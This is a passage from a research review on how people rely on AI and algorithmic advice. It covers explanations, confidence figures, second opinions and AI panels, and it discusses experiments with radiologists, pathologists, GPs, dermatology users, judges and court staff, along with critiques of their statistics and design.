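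The idea-screening experiment showed no difference on objective criteria, which also fits the support account. A screener can check whether a proposal meets an objective requirement, so a paragraph about it adds little. It is harder to check whether an idea is promising, so a good argument can have more influence. Lane's mouse-movement data showed that screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's objective reasons for failing an entry overrode the AI more often, especially when they had an explanation.

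The account doesn't predict the result for extreme persuasion in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, unless readers found those explanations less credible, which is possible because they contained exaggerated and manipulative language. The AI's reputation may also matter. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of predictions about business processes, found signs that explanations listing the most important factors reduced agreement when the AI's accuracy was low, while explanations had little effect on agreement when it was high. People therefore seem to treat an explanation as support by default, but its content or source can give them reason not to.

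### Confidence figures

Unlike an explanation, which gives reasons for an answer, a confidence figure shows how much to trust it. This information can help even when people already know the AI's overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time in half of its cases and 50% of the time in the other half, while an officer is right 60% of the time in both. An officer who always follows the AI will be right in 70% of cases. If accurate confidence figures show which half a case belongs to, the officer can follow the AI in the first half and decide alone in the second, and will be right in 75%.

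A good confidence figure should therefore raise reliance in some cases and lower it in others. Average reliance may not change, so a study that reports only the average could miss the benefit.

Khanna and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy among the research suggesting that showing people the AI's uncertainty should protect them from over-reliance. Several members of the team led by Marusich found in 2021 that explanations did not lead to better decisions than a prediction alone, but in 2024 they found that information about uncertainty did.

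SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts experiments by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch in which people caught 16.2% of a language model's errors when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. Cohen and colleagues warned of a "Persuasion Paradox" in the first version of their paper. In an August 2026 revision, they dropped that claim and reported that the differences among the four kinds of support tested fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

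That is weak evidence of a difference, and it doesn't show that the kinds of support are equally good. The test also covers all four together, so it doesn't show how explanations compare with confidence figures. Even when they could see the figure, people missed more than 60% of the errors.

Combining probabilities with an explanation may cancel the benefit. In the experiment with medical students, adding an explanation to wrong advice lowered accuracy by 3.1 points when the AI gave a single recommendation and by 6.6 points when it gave probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities made students doubtful and the explanation then made them falsely certain. The explanations may also have differed, since the one in the paper's example with probabilities repeated the percentages and made a case for both drugs.

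Adding an explanation lowered accuracy more for students who saw probabilities, but those students may not have ended up the least accurate. If probabilities alone had raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong, then compared with students given a bare recommendation, those who saw probabilities and an explanation would have ended 1.6 points lower, and those who saw a single recommendation and an explanation 3.1 points lower. The effect of adding an explanation depends on what people would have done without it, so a designer needs the accuracy of all four groups.

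Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is unusually confident. They calculate that this would achieve 70% of the best possible benefit, compared with 52% for explaining every recommendation. No participant used such a display. It would work only if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy.

### A second opinion

A second opinion can contradict the AI, which an explanation written to justify the AI's answer seldom does. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested second opinions in three experiments with 428, 516 and 336 people. With the help of an AI's answer, participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first two experiments, some also saw a second opinion on every review.

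Showing a second opinion beside the AI's output reduced over-reliance on the AI and increased under-reliance, especially when the second opinions often disagreed with the AI. In the first experiment, overall accuracy did not change significantly, though people took longer and became more confident in their correct answers. In the second, the effects were similar whether people were told the opinion came from a person or another AI, so its content seems to have mattered more than its source.

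Reducing over-reliance might not improve accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a second adviser, whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, is right in 70.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second adviser agrees with the AI | 56 | 6 |
| Second adviser disagrees with the AI | 24 | 14 |

Someone who rejected the AI at every disagreement would correct 14 errors and introduce 24. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in their data, where the second opinion often disagreed with a correct AI recommendation and was therefore less helpful.

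The disagreement is still useful. In the example, the AI is right in 90% of the cases where the advisers agree and 63% of those where they disagree. A second opinion can therefore serve the same purpose as a confidence figure, provided people treat disagreement as a reason to look again and not as proof that the AI is wrong.

In their third experiment, Lu and colleagues let people request the second opinion. Across all participants, the results resembled those of the first two experiments, except that people did not take longer to decide. Among people who made at least one request, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The team compared these people with similar participants who had no second opinions, but people who ask for help may differ in ways that this comparison does not account for.

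### Panels of AIs

Several AIs that agree can be more persuasive than one. Tsuchiya and Baba gave people advice from one, three or five AIs on predictions about income, reoffending and speed dating. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that reaches its answer through a series of questions about the case, and each was right in 35 of 50 test cases. Participants answered first, then saw each AI's prediction and explanation in turn, and answered again. This study and a second one, on how the advice looked, involved 348 people in total.

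People were more accurate with a small panel of AIs than with a single AI, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. When the AIs largely agreed, people over-relied on them. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

Following a unanimous panel can be reasonable. If three AIs answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right in 34.3% of cases and all three wrong in 2.7%. When they agree, they are right about 93% of the time. But if they always make the same errors, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree, the same as one AI alone. The decision trees fell somewhere in between, because Tsuchiya and Baba chose a varied set but all the trees for a task came from the same 500 training cases.

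An official looking at three matching answers can't tell how independent they are. A company could make an answer look much better supported than it was by showing outputs from three versions of the same model.

The experiment also used whatever level of agreement arose among the AIs in each case, rather than assigning it at random. Cases on which the AIs agree may differ from the others in ways that also affect people. The finding that a lone dissenter helps would be stronger if the researchers had added or removed the dissent in otherwise identical cases. In the second study, human-like presentation made the AIs seem more useful in some tasks but did not increase conformity on average.

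### Seeing only one of two possible scores

Most officials see a single score, which doesn't show that an equally good model might have produced a different one. If they give that score much weight, the decision about a person could depend on an arbitrary choice of model. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, with 19,545 real applications to a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle.

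The team trained two models to predict admission, one on applications from a single earlier year and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but on a scale from 1 to 10 they gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, alongside each application. The researchers had no reason to think either model was worse, so they avoided the ethical problem of showing officers a deliberately false score.

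| Applicants with different scores | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score (7,166) | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.3 points |
| Model 2 gave the higher score (7,139) | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.6 points |
| All (14,305) | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.4 points |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions. That may be right, but so few applicants were admitted that small differences matter. The overall estimate of 0.42 percentage points has a margin of error of about 0.65. The higher score could therefore have made no difference, or it could have raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter, from 4% to 5%.

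When the two scores differed, the average gap was also only about two points, and many applicants had little chance of admission with either score. But there was no sign of an effect even among applicants who scored 9 or 10 on at least one model, whose chances were much better. Larger gaps did not have consistently larger effects either. Some gaps seemed to favour applicants with the higher displayed score, while others seemed to harm them.

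This result is very different from that of Vaccaro and Waldo's laboratory experiment, where people's ratings moved by more than half of any change in the displayed risk score. Their participants had little more than a short profile, whereas admissions officers had essays, recommendation letters and school records. The fuller file may have diluted the score's influence, but this would not be the usual dilution effect, which involves irrelevant information, because most of the file was relevant. The officers were also professionals making real decisions, and the university used the score mainly to help them decide which applications deserved early attention. Admission is also a yes-or-no outcome, so an officer's opinion can change without changing the result.

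Nobody saw both scores for the same applicant, so the experiment can't show whether revealing the disagreement would help. A university could test this by showing one score for some applicants and both for others. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that officers who saw two conflicting scores might rely less on either, even when one was reliable.

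## Experiments with clinicians

Most participants in the experiments so far had no training in the task, so they had little reason to prefer their own answer to an AI's. Clinicians are skilled, and experiments can give them X-rays, tissue images and patient histories much like those they see at work. Their skill might keep them from following a wrong AI output, or it might lead them to dismiss a right one.

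Clinicians' time is expensive, and two of the experiments below had only 19 and 28 participants. No patient was at risk in any of the experiments, but this may have affected how clinicians performed less than one might expect. For the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025), 227 radiologists read X-rays of past patients. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed those patients, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

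### AI flags on veterinary X-rays

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran an early direct test of order with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a percentage for every finding and added a red triangle, or flag, to those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists had simultaneous display (the paper's "one-step workflow") and eight had judgment-first display (its "two-step workflow"). The correct answer was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

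| | Simultaneous display | Judgment-first display |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Would ask a colleague about a finding they marked but the AI didn't flag | 11% | 6% |

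The top row is not very informative because the AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have matched it 89% of the time. The second row is more useful. Radiologists accepted more of the AI's flags when they saw them from the start, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.07, one-sided test).

Early flags seem to have improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, but the 4-point gap in the second case could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 91% with simultaneous display, 90% with judgment-first display and 94% for the AI alone.

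The strongest evidence comes from findings close to the 60% cut-off. Everyone with access to the AI output could see the percentage, so the step from 59% to 60% added a red triangle but almost no information. With simultaneous display, radiologists marked 20% of findings as present when the AI's figure was between 55% and 59%, and 48% when it was between 60% and 65%. With judgment-first display, the share rose from 25% to 40%.

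The triangle did not cause all of this. After seeing a flag, the judgment-first group added a finding only 47 times (about 4% of flagged findings), which can't easily account for a rise of 15 points. The findings just above the cut-off were probably easier to see. The extra rise of 13 points with simultaneous display is therefore a better estimate of what early flags added. It suggests that an output's form can influence experts even when they have the underlying number.

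Fogliato and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to anchoring. It could also have arisen because the flags guided the radiologists' search. The effect came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health, where radiologists accepted 76% of flags with simultaneous display and 65% with judgment-first display. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The team compared critical and non-critical findings only after seeing the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. Several participants said the AI was most helpful with minor or incidental findings, which a radiologist might not look for without a prompt.

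In the lay experiments on rearrest and face matching, the AI had more influence when it came after the person's own answer. In that order it had less influence on the veterinary radiologists, who changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI output. They reversed about 5% of the answers that disagreed with it, while participants in the face-matching experiment reversed 43.6%. Expertise or the interface may explain the difference. The lay participants had one question per case and were shown it again after the AI output, whereas the radiologists had 33 answers per X-ray and could move on without reopening any.

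Judgment-first display did not slow the radiologists on average, although times varied so much that a real difference could have gone undetected. It felt slower to them, however, and they rated the AI's contribution to their speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the group with simultaneous display. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the simultaneous group.

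When radiologists marked a critical finding that the AI did not flag, they said they would ask for a colleague's view 22% of the time with simultaneous display and 9% of the time with judgment-first display. Fogliato and colleagues think this suggests that people who saw the AI from the start considered its output more seriously. If so, early display might lead radiologists to follow more wrong flags but also to send more disputed cases to a colleague, who could catch some of the errors. The question was hypothetical, however, and because some participants never asked for a second opinion, a few individuals could have produced the gap.

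### Chest X-rays and patient history

The veterinary radiologists saw a single image and no clinical notes. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether such notes and AI predictions each help radiologists. Their radiologists read chest X-rays alone, with the AI's percentages, with the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and did not use the history.

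The team combined three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read each patient's X-ray only once, so they had no earlier answer to remember. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read every case under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, which let the team compare each radiologist's readings across conditions. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The team checked answers against the average judgment of five chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history.

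The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most would have done better by copying it. Seeing its predictions brought their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history improved accuracy slightly, reducing the average distance from the specialists' answer by 4.0%, or about 0.9 points on an average miss of 22. Part of this gain may have arisen because the specialists had read the history too. The history did not detectably change the benefit of the AI. Using the AI slowed radiologists by about 4%.

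The zero average combines gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its percentage was in the middle of the scale. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and harmed those who had been confident that the condition was absent.

To explain this pattern, the team modelled how each radiologist's estimate changed:

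log-odds with AI = b × evidence from AI + d × log-odds without AI

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and on this scale separate pieces of evidence can be added together. A radiologist who followed probability theory would give full weight to the AI's evidence (b = 1) and to their own (d = 1), counting as the AI's evidence only what it added to their own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

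The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The model fitted best when it included this mistake, which the team calls signal dependence neglect. It can push an estimate in the wrong direction.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance of it, then sees an AI prediction of 30%. Compared with the 10% base rate, 30% is evidence for the condition and multiplies the odds by nearly 4. A radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence will therefore raise the estimate, to 59% if b is 0.26 and the model's constant term is ignored. But if the AI has already taken account of most of what the radiologist saw, the estimate should fall towards 30%.

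The researchers used the model to predict how someone who made only this second mistake would react to the AI, and sorted the readings by that prediction. The last column gives the AI's measured effect on the radiologists' average miss.

| Predicted reaction to the AI | Share of readings | Measured effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | 11.1 points smaller |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | 3.3 points larger |
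| Wrong direction | 21.5% | 4.3 points larger |

The AI greatly improved a quarter of readings and caused smaller losses in the rest, so the three effects, weighted by their shares of the readings, add up to almost exactly zero.

This account depends on a machine-learning model's estimate of the correct reaction, and the team had not preregistered this part of the analysis. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the radiologists reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI.

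### Tumour-cell estimates under time pressure

The chest X-ray experiment had no time limit. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated tumour-cell percentages, with a 10-second countdown on half of the images in each round. Their average reliance ratio was 0.51, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its number.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
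| Average miss without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average miss with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (ratio) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Regression weight on the AI's number | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Regression weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The team concludes that time pressure strengthens anchoring. Experts did seem to give the AI's number more weight when hurried, but part of the increase may come from the method. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one session to the next, and the ratio counts any change as reliance. A noisier first estimate is also a worse predictor of the second, so the regression gives less weight to the expert's first estimate and more to the AI's number. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the change was noise.

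Even if the increase was real, it could be sensible, because experts who make larger errors should rely more on the AI. If the AI's errors were unrelated to the experts' errors and about as large as those the experts made without time pressure, the ideal weight on the AI would rise from 0.50 to 0.56 under the countdown. The observed change was close to that, but the AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

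The AI reduced the average error in experts' estimates by about 2.4 percentage points. But pathologists also need to know whether a sample reaches 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert's estimate moved across that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Some of those estimates might have crossed the threshold without the AI, since an expert's estimate can easily change from 24% to 26% in two weeks.

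The countdown did not make these new errors more common, with 19 in each condition. They were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but there were too few for a reliable comparison.

The regression weight on the AI's number was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that the experts recognised poor advice to some extent, but the difference exaggerates how well they did so. In many of the cases where the AI was closer, the expert's first estimate happened to be unusually bad. A second estimate would then tend to be nearer the truth, and so nearer the AI's number, even if the expert ignored the AI.

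More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which could protect them from bad advice but also make them miss good advice. Agarwal and colleagues mention a 2024 reanalysis of their data in which radiologists' characteristics did not predict who benefited from AI, so experience may not be a reliable basis for deciding who should have it.

Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which people relied more on automation when rushed, and a 2022 experiment in which they relied on it less. A countdown on each image is also an unusual kind of pressure. Pathologists with a backlog can decide which samples deserve more time, and an AI output might influence that choice as well as the estimate.

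### Cancer risk and the decision to refer

A clinician can accept an AI's risk estimate and still disagree about what to do. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, measured risk judgments and decisions separately. They gave 200 general practitioners (GPs) in England descriptions of nine fictional patients with possible bowel cancer. For each patient, the GPs said how likely they were to make an urgent referral, on a five-point scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", and rated the cancer risk as negligible, low, medium or high. The GPs then saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk as a percentage, were reminded of their own answers and could revise both.

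The GPs kept the same referral answer 75% of the time and the same risk category 65% of the time. When they changed their answers, they became less likely to refer in 268 cases and more likely in 176, and they lowered the risk category 429 times and raised it 195 times.

English guidance recommends referral when the risk of cancer is at least 3%. The share of answers that followed this rule rose from 68.7% to 74.7% if "uncertain" answers count as not following it. If they are excluded, the share rose only from 84.6% to 86.5%, just short of statistical significance. The algorithm seems mainly to have helped undecided GPs make a decision.

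Some of this improvement comes from the experiment's design, because the same risk calculator supplied both the percentage on the screen and the standard for a correct referral. A GP who trusted the calculator completely and applied the 3% rule would have scored 100%, so the experiment can't detect over-reliance.

Afterwards, the GPs rated the benefits and harms of referral in general. Those who saw greater benefits for patients had been more likely to refer, even after the researchers adjusted for how risky the GPs had judged each case to be. GPs who thought missing a cancer was much worse than an unnecessary referral had also been more likely to refer. The algorithm did not significantly weaken either link.

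A 3% threshold means about 33 referrals for each cancer found. On average, the GPs said they would accept 43 referrals of patients without cancer to find one patient with it, and 17% would accept 90 or more. Someone who accepts 90 should refer at a risk of about 1%. This GP could believe an algorithm's estimate of 2% entirely and still refer the patient. A researcher who counted the referral as under-reliance would be mistaking a disagreement about the threshold for a disagreement about the risk. (The number a GP gave did not reliably predict their referrals, perhaps because doctors seldom think in such ratios.)

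### Explanations for physicians and lay people

Training may matter more when an AI gives reasons for its answer. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compares how lay people and physicians use AI to diagnose skin conditions from images. The team, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University and including Tschandl, Daneshjou and Ghassemi, ran one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care physicians. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, they compared four forms of help: a prediction with only a confidence level, similar images, a heat map of the important regions, and a language model's explanation in plain words.

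According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the other forms of help did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. They also often became more confident, even in wrong answers. This resembles the result for medical students.

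The physicians' overall accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* states that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

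Physicians also resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says the persuasive effect fades sharply, though not completely, with clinical training. This is plausible because physicians can check an explanation against what they know about skin disease. But the two groups were in separate experiments, and physicians differ from the lay participants in more than their training.

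HospiMedica reports that people in the study relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own assessment, and suggests that users should commit to a first diagnosis before seeing the AI output. The veterinary experiment found an effect in the same direction. But committing to an answer first doesn't guarantee protection against wrong advice. The medical students had all recorded their beliefs before seeing the AI's advice, and explanations of wrong advice still made them less accurate.

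Explanations have helped physicians in at least one experiment. Spitzer, Hendriks and co-authors (2026) gave physicians radiology cases with a language model's diagnosis. A step-by-step account of the model's reasoning raised accuracy by 7.2% compared with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.040) and by 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses. The team suggests that seeing the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. A radiologist can compare each step with the image, which may be harder for a primary care physician given a vague description of a skin lesion. The skin study also found no significant harm to physicians, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

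### Too much weight or too little

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists give AI too little weight, while Rosbach and colleagues present a reliance of 0.51 as evidence of anchoring. The findings look contradictory partly because their numbers are on different scales.

In another example, the condition again affects 10% of patients, but the radiologist puts the chance at 20% and the AI predicts 80%. With the estimated weights of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.87 on the radiologist's own, the radiologist moves to about 43%, a weight of advice of 0.39. In the earlier example, the same weights moved a radiologist from 50% to 59% when the AI predicted 30%, a weight of advice of −0.45. Because the same model weights can produce such different weights of advice, the 0.26 in the radiology model can't be compared directly with the 0.51 in pathology.

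The GP results show how much the response scale matters. In a 2022 experiment by Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, GPs gave cancer risks as numbers, and Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of advice of about 0.54. The later experiment used coarser scales, and most answers did not change at all. Similarly, lay people's yes-or-no predictions of rearrest often stayed the same when their percentage estimates changed. Many GPs also had no reason to change their decisions because they already agreed with the algorithm.

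Giving the AI's output little weight was a mistake in the chest X-ray experiment, because the AI outperformed most radiologists. In the pathology experiment, the average weight of 0.51 may have been too low for the images the AI read well and too high for those it read badly.

The effect of an AI output also depends on the task. When radiologists check an image for 33 findings, an AI flag can draw their attention to something they would have missed, and its timing affects where they look. A pathologist who estimates one percentage has already looked at the relevant cells, so the AI's number is mainly a second estimate to weigh against their own. A GP's decision to refer a patient depends on both the risk of cancer and how bad it would be to miss one.

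The same person can also give an AI output too much weight in some cases and too little in others. The chest radiologists moved too little when the AI was confident and they were unsure, and moved the wrong way in about a fifth of readings. Training that encouraged them to trust the AI more would help with the first problem but could make the second worse, because they would move further in the wrong direction.

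## Experiments with judges and court staff

Judges and probation officers, like clinicians, have experience with the kinds of cases they decide. But a sentence usually depends on how much punishment the offender deserves as well as how likely they are to reoffend, and a risk score estimates only the likelihood of reoffending.

The scores in the experiments below resemble simple statistics more than the output of recent AI models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on criminal justice risk tools in *Man and Machine* (2026) and concluded that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for nine factors, and COMPAS seems to work much like a weighted sum. They found only one machine learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The experiments therefore concern the display of algorithmic scores in general, and a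 judge might respond differently to a fluent assessment from a language model.

These pretrial tools are useful but limited. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which the tools, given one defendant who got into trouble and one who didn't, scored the first higher between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge who has other useful evidence therefore has good reason not to follow the score completely.

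### Six Pennsylvania cases

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission was developing a risk scale for judges and wanted to know how best to present it. For *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (2016), Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues emailed a survey to people who worked in the courts of four counties. The 200 respondents were 73 probation officers, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders, 24 judges and 16 others. The researchers give no separate results for the judges.

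Each person read one-page summaries of six real cases and rated the chance that each offender would be rearrested within three years. They then saw each offender's score, from 0 to 14, and the rearrest rate for people with that score. Finally, they rated the chance again and chose a sentence.

One group saw only the total score, a second also saw the points for each factor that had raised the score, and a third saw the possible and actual points for all eight factors. Within each group, half saw the rearrest rates in a bar graph and half in a table. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

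| Case | Rearrest rate for the score | First rating | Second rating | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% | None |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% | 15% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% | 39% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% | None |
| Drugs 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 21% |
| Drugs 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% | 36% |

The average rating shifted by 4.2 percentage points across the six cases. It fell significantly in four of them, each time towards the tool's rate. The small rises in the other two could be due to chance. People left 55% of their ratings unchanged, but they answered in bands of ten points, so someone who moved from 48% to 42% would have recorded no change.

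Ruback and colleagues conclude that officials treat risk information differently for different crimes and cases. Part of the variation may reflect how far the first rating was from the tool's rate. The second drug case produced the largest shift, but it also had by far the largest gap between the two, and people closed about the same share of that gap as in the first theft case. In the two cases with the highest score, the first ratings were already fairly close to the tool's rate.

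Even the largest of these shares is only about equal to the average weight of 0.37 that lay people gave a similar tool in the judgment-first experiment on rearrest. Ruback and colleagues suggest that the officials may have trusted their own expertise, not taken a simulation seriously, or thought the score added nothing because the summary already contained the facts behind it. That last belief would be partly mistaken, because someone can know an offender's age and record without knowing how often people with that age and record are arrested again.

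The team also found no sign that risk information made punishment harsher, since all six offenders had actually gone to prison and only 28% to 78% of participants chose prison. This comparison is weak because the original reports were 14 to 31 pages long and no group in the experiment chose a sentence without seeing a score.

### Amount of detail and format

The amount of detail had no significant effect on the ratings, though Ruback and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few participants to detect one. The choice between graph and table affected the ratings only for the burglaries. Ratings were about 3 points higher with the graph in the first case and about 3 points lower in the second.

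Even this result is doubtful, because the published averages for the graph and the table appear to combine the first and second ratings, and so include judgments that people made before seeing the score for that case. The evidence was also modest (p < 0.04), and the team ran many tests.

The participants nevertheless ranked the full list of factors with a graph first among the six versions, and the bare score with a table last. In later focus groups, court staff again asked for the full information, but most wanted the score to be just one more piece of information for the judge. Some worried that the score might reflect bias in arrests. Ruback and colleagues suggest reminding officials of such limits, which is also the purpose of written warnings attached to scores.

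The experiment doesn't rule out that form sometimes matters, because a graph and a table of the same percentages are quite similar. Ruback and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found in 2000 that people perceived more risk in "1 in 10" than in "10 percent", probably because a frequency is easier to picture. In 2011 Scurich and John compared "26 percent likely to be violent" with "74 percent likely to be nonviolent". The first wording led to more decisions to commit the person, which Ruback and colleagues attribute to a strong aversion to loss.

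Both wordings in each pair give the same chance, so it is hard to justify a different decision just because a file uses "26% violent" instead of "74% nonviolent." A reader might take a human writer's choice of words as a hint about the case, but software that prints the same phrase in every file provides no such hint.

A tool can also compare a defendant with other people. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* lists percentile ranks and risk ratios, as well as categories, among the ways to report a score. Suppose 5% of defendants commit a violent offence and one defendant's chance is 10%. A file could give that chance as "10%", "1 in 10" or "twice the average". All three are accurate, but an officer who sees only "twice the average" can't tell whether the chance is 10% or 60%.

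### The same score for a poor and an affluent defendant

A score can also change how judges interpret the other facts of a case. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) randomly gave 340 judges one of four versions of a drug case. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk information. Judges could choose probation, jail or prison.

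Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the estimated chance that a judge would choose jail or prison for a poor defendant and for an affluent one. The poor defendant was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and the affluent one was a computer technician with a degree.

| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
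|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

The two changes almost cancel, so a study that reported only the average for both defendants would have found no effect of risk information.

Skeem and colleagues think the information changed which question judges were answering when they considered the defendant's poverty. Judges may see poverty as a partial excuse when they ask how much someone is to blame, but as a warning sign when they ask whether that person will offend again. In a survey the team cites, eight in ten judges said a sentence should take account of both blame and risk, so they could view poverty either way.

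This explanation is plausible, but the team came up with it after seeing the result, having tentatively expected no such reversal. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of raising the subject. A sentence reminding judges to consider the risk of reoffending might have had the same effect without a score. Adding a group that gets only the reminder could test this.

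Some risk tools already include education or neighbourhood disadvantage, so if the explanation is right, some judges may have counted the same fact twice, much as the chest radiologists did.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Judges were 13.7 percentage points less likely to sentence the poor defendant to jail or prison than the affluent one when they had no risk information, and 16.8 points more likely when they had it. That is a change of about 30 points, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way because each group had only roughly 85 judges. The team also chose a case in which both probation and incarceration were reasonable, because irrelevant considerations are most likely to influence judges in such cases. They expect a weaker effect in a real courtroom.

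### A score that agrees with the file

Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, found much less influence in an experiment with 139 judges. Each judge read about an adolescent boy who had committed a theft. In some versions he had a history of violence, trouble at school and a suspected gang affiliation, and in others he had a steady job and strong family ties. Half of the versions also included a risk tool's rating, which was high for the first boy and low for the second.

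| Recommendation | Without the tool's rating | With the tool's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive placement, high-risk boy | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| Restrictive placement, low-risk boy | 2.9% | 0% |
| Intensive programme, high-risk boy | 78.6% | 96.0% |
| Intensive programme, low-risk boy | 16.1% | 12.1% |

The rating did not significantly change where judges would place either boy or how they saw his character. It seems to have made them more likely to recommend an intensive programme for the high-risk boy, although the test of whether the rating strengthened the link between risk and programme fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). Their programme recommendations for him also varied less, though this may be partly because answers near the top of the scale have little room to differ.

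Jonnson and Viljoen point out that the rating always agreed with the description, so judges could have worked out the risk without it. The rating was perhaps too predictable to have much effect. Judges had also answered questions about risk tools before reading the case, and those whose version didn't mention a tool may have assumed that someone had used one.

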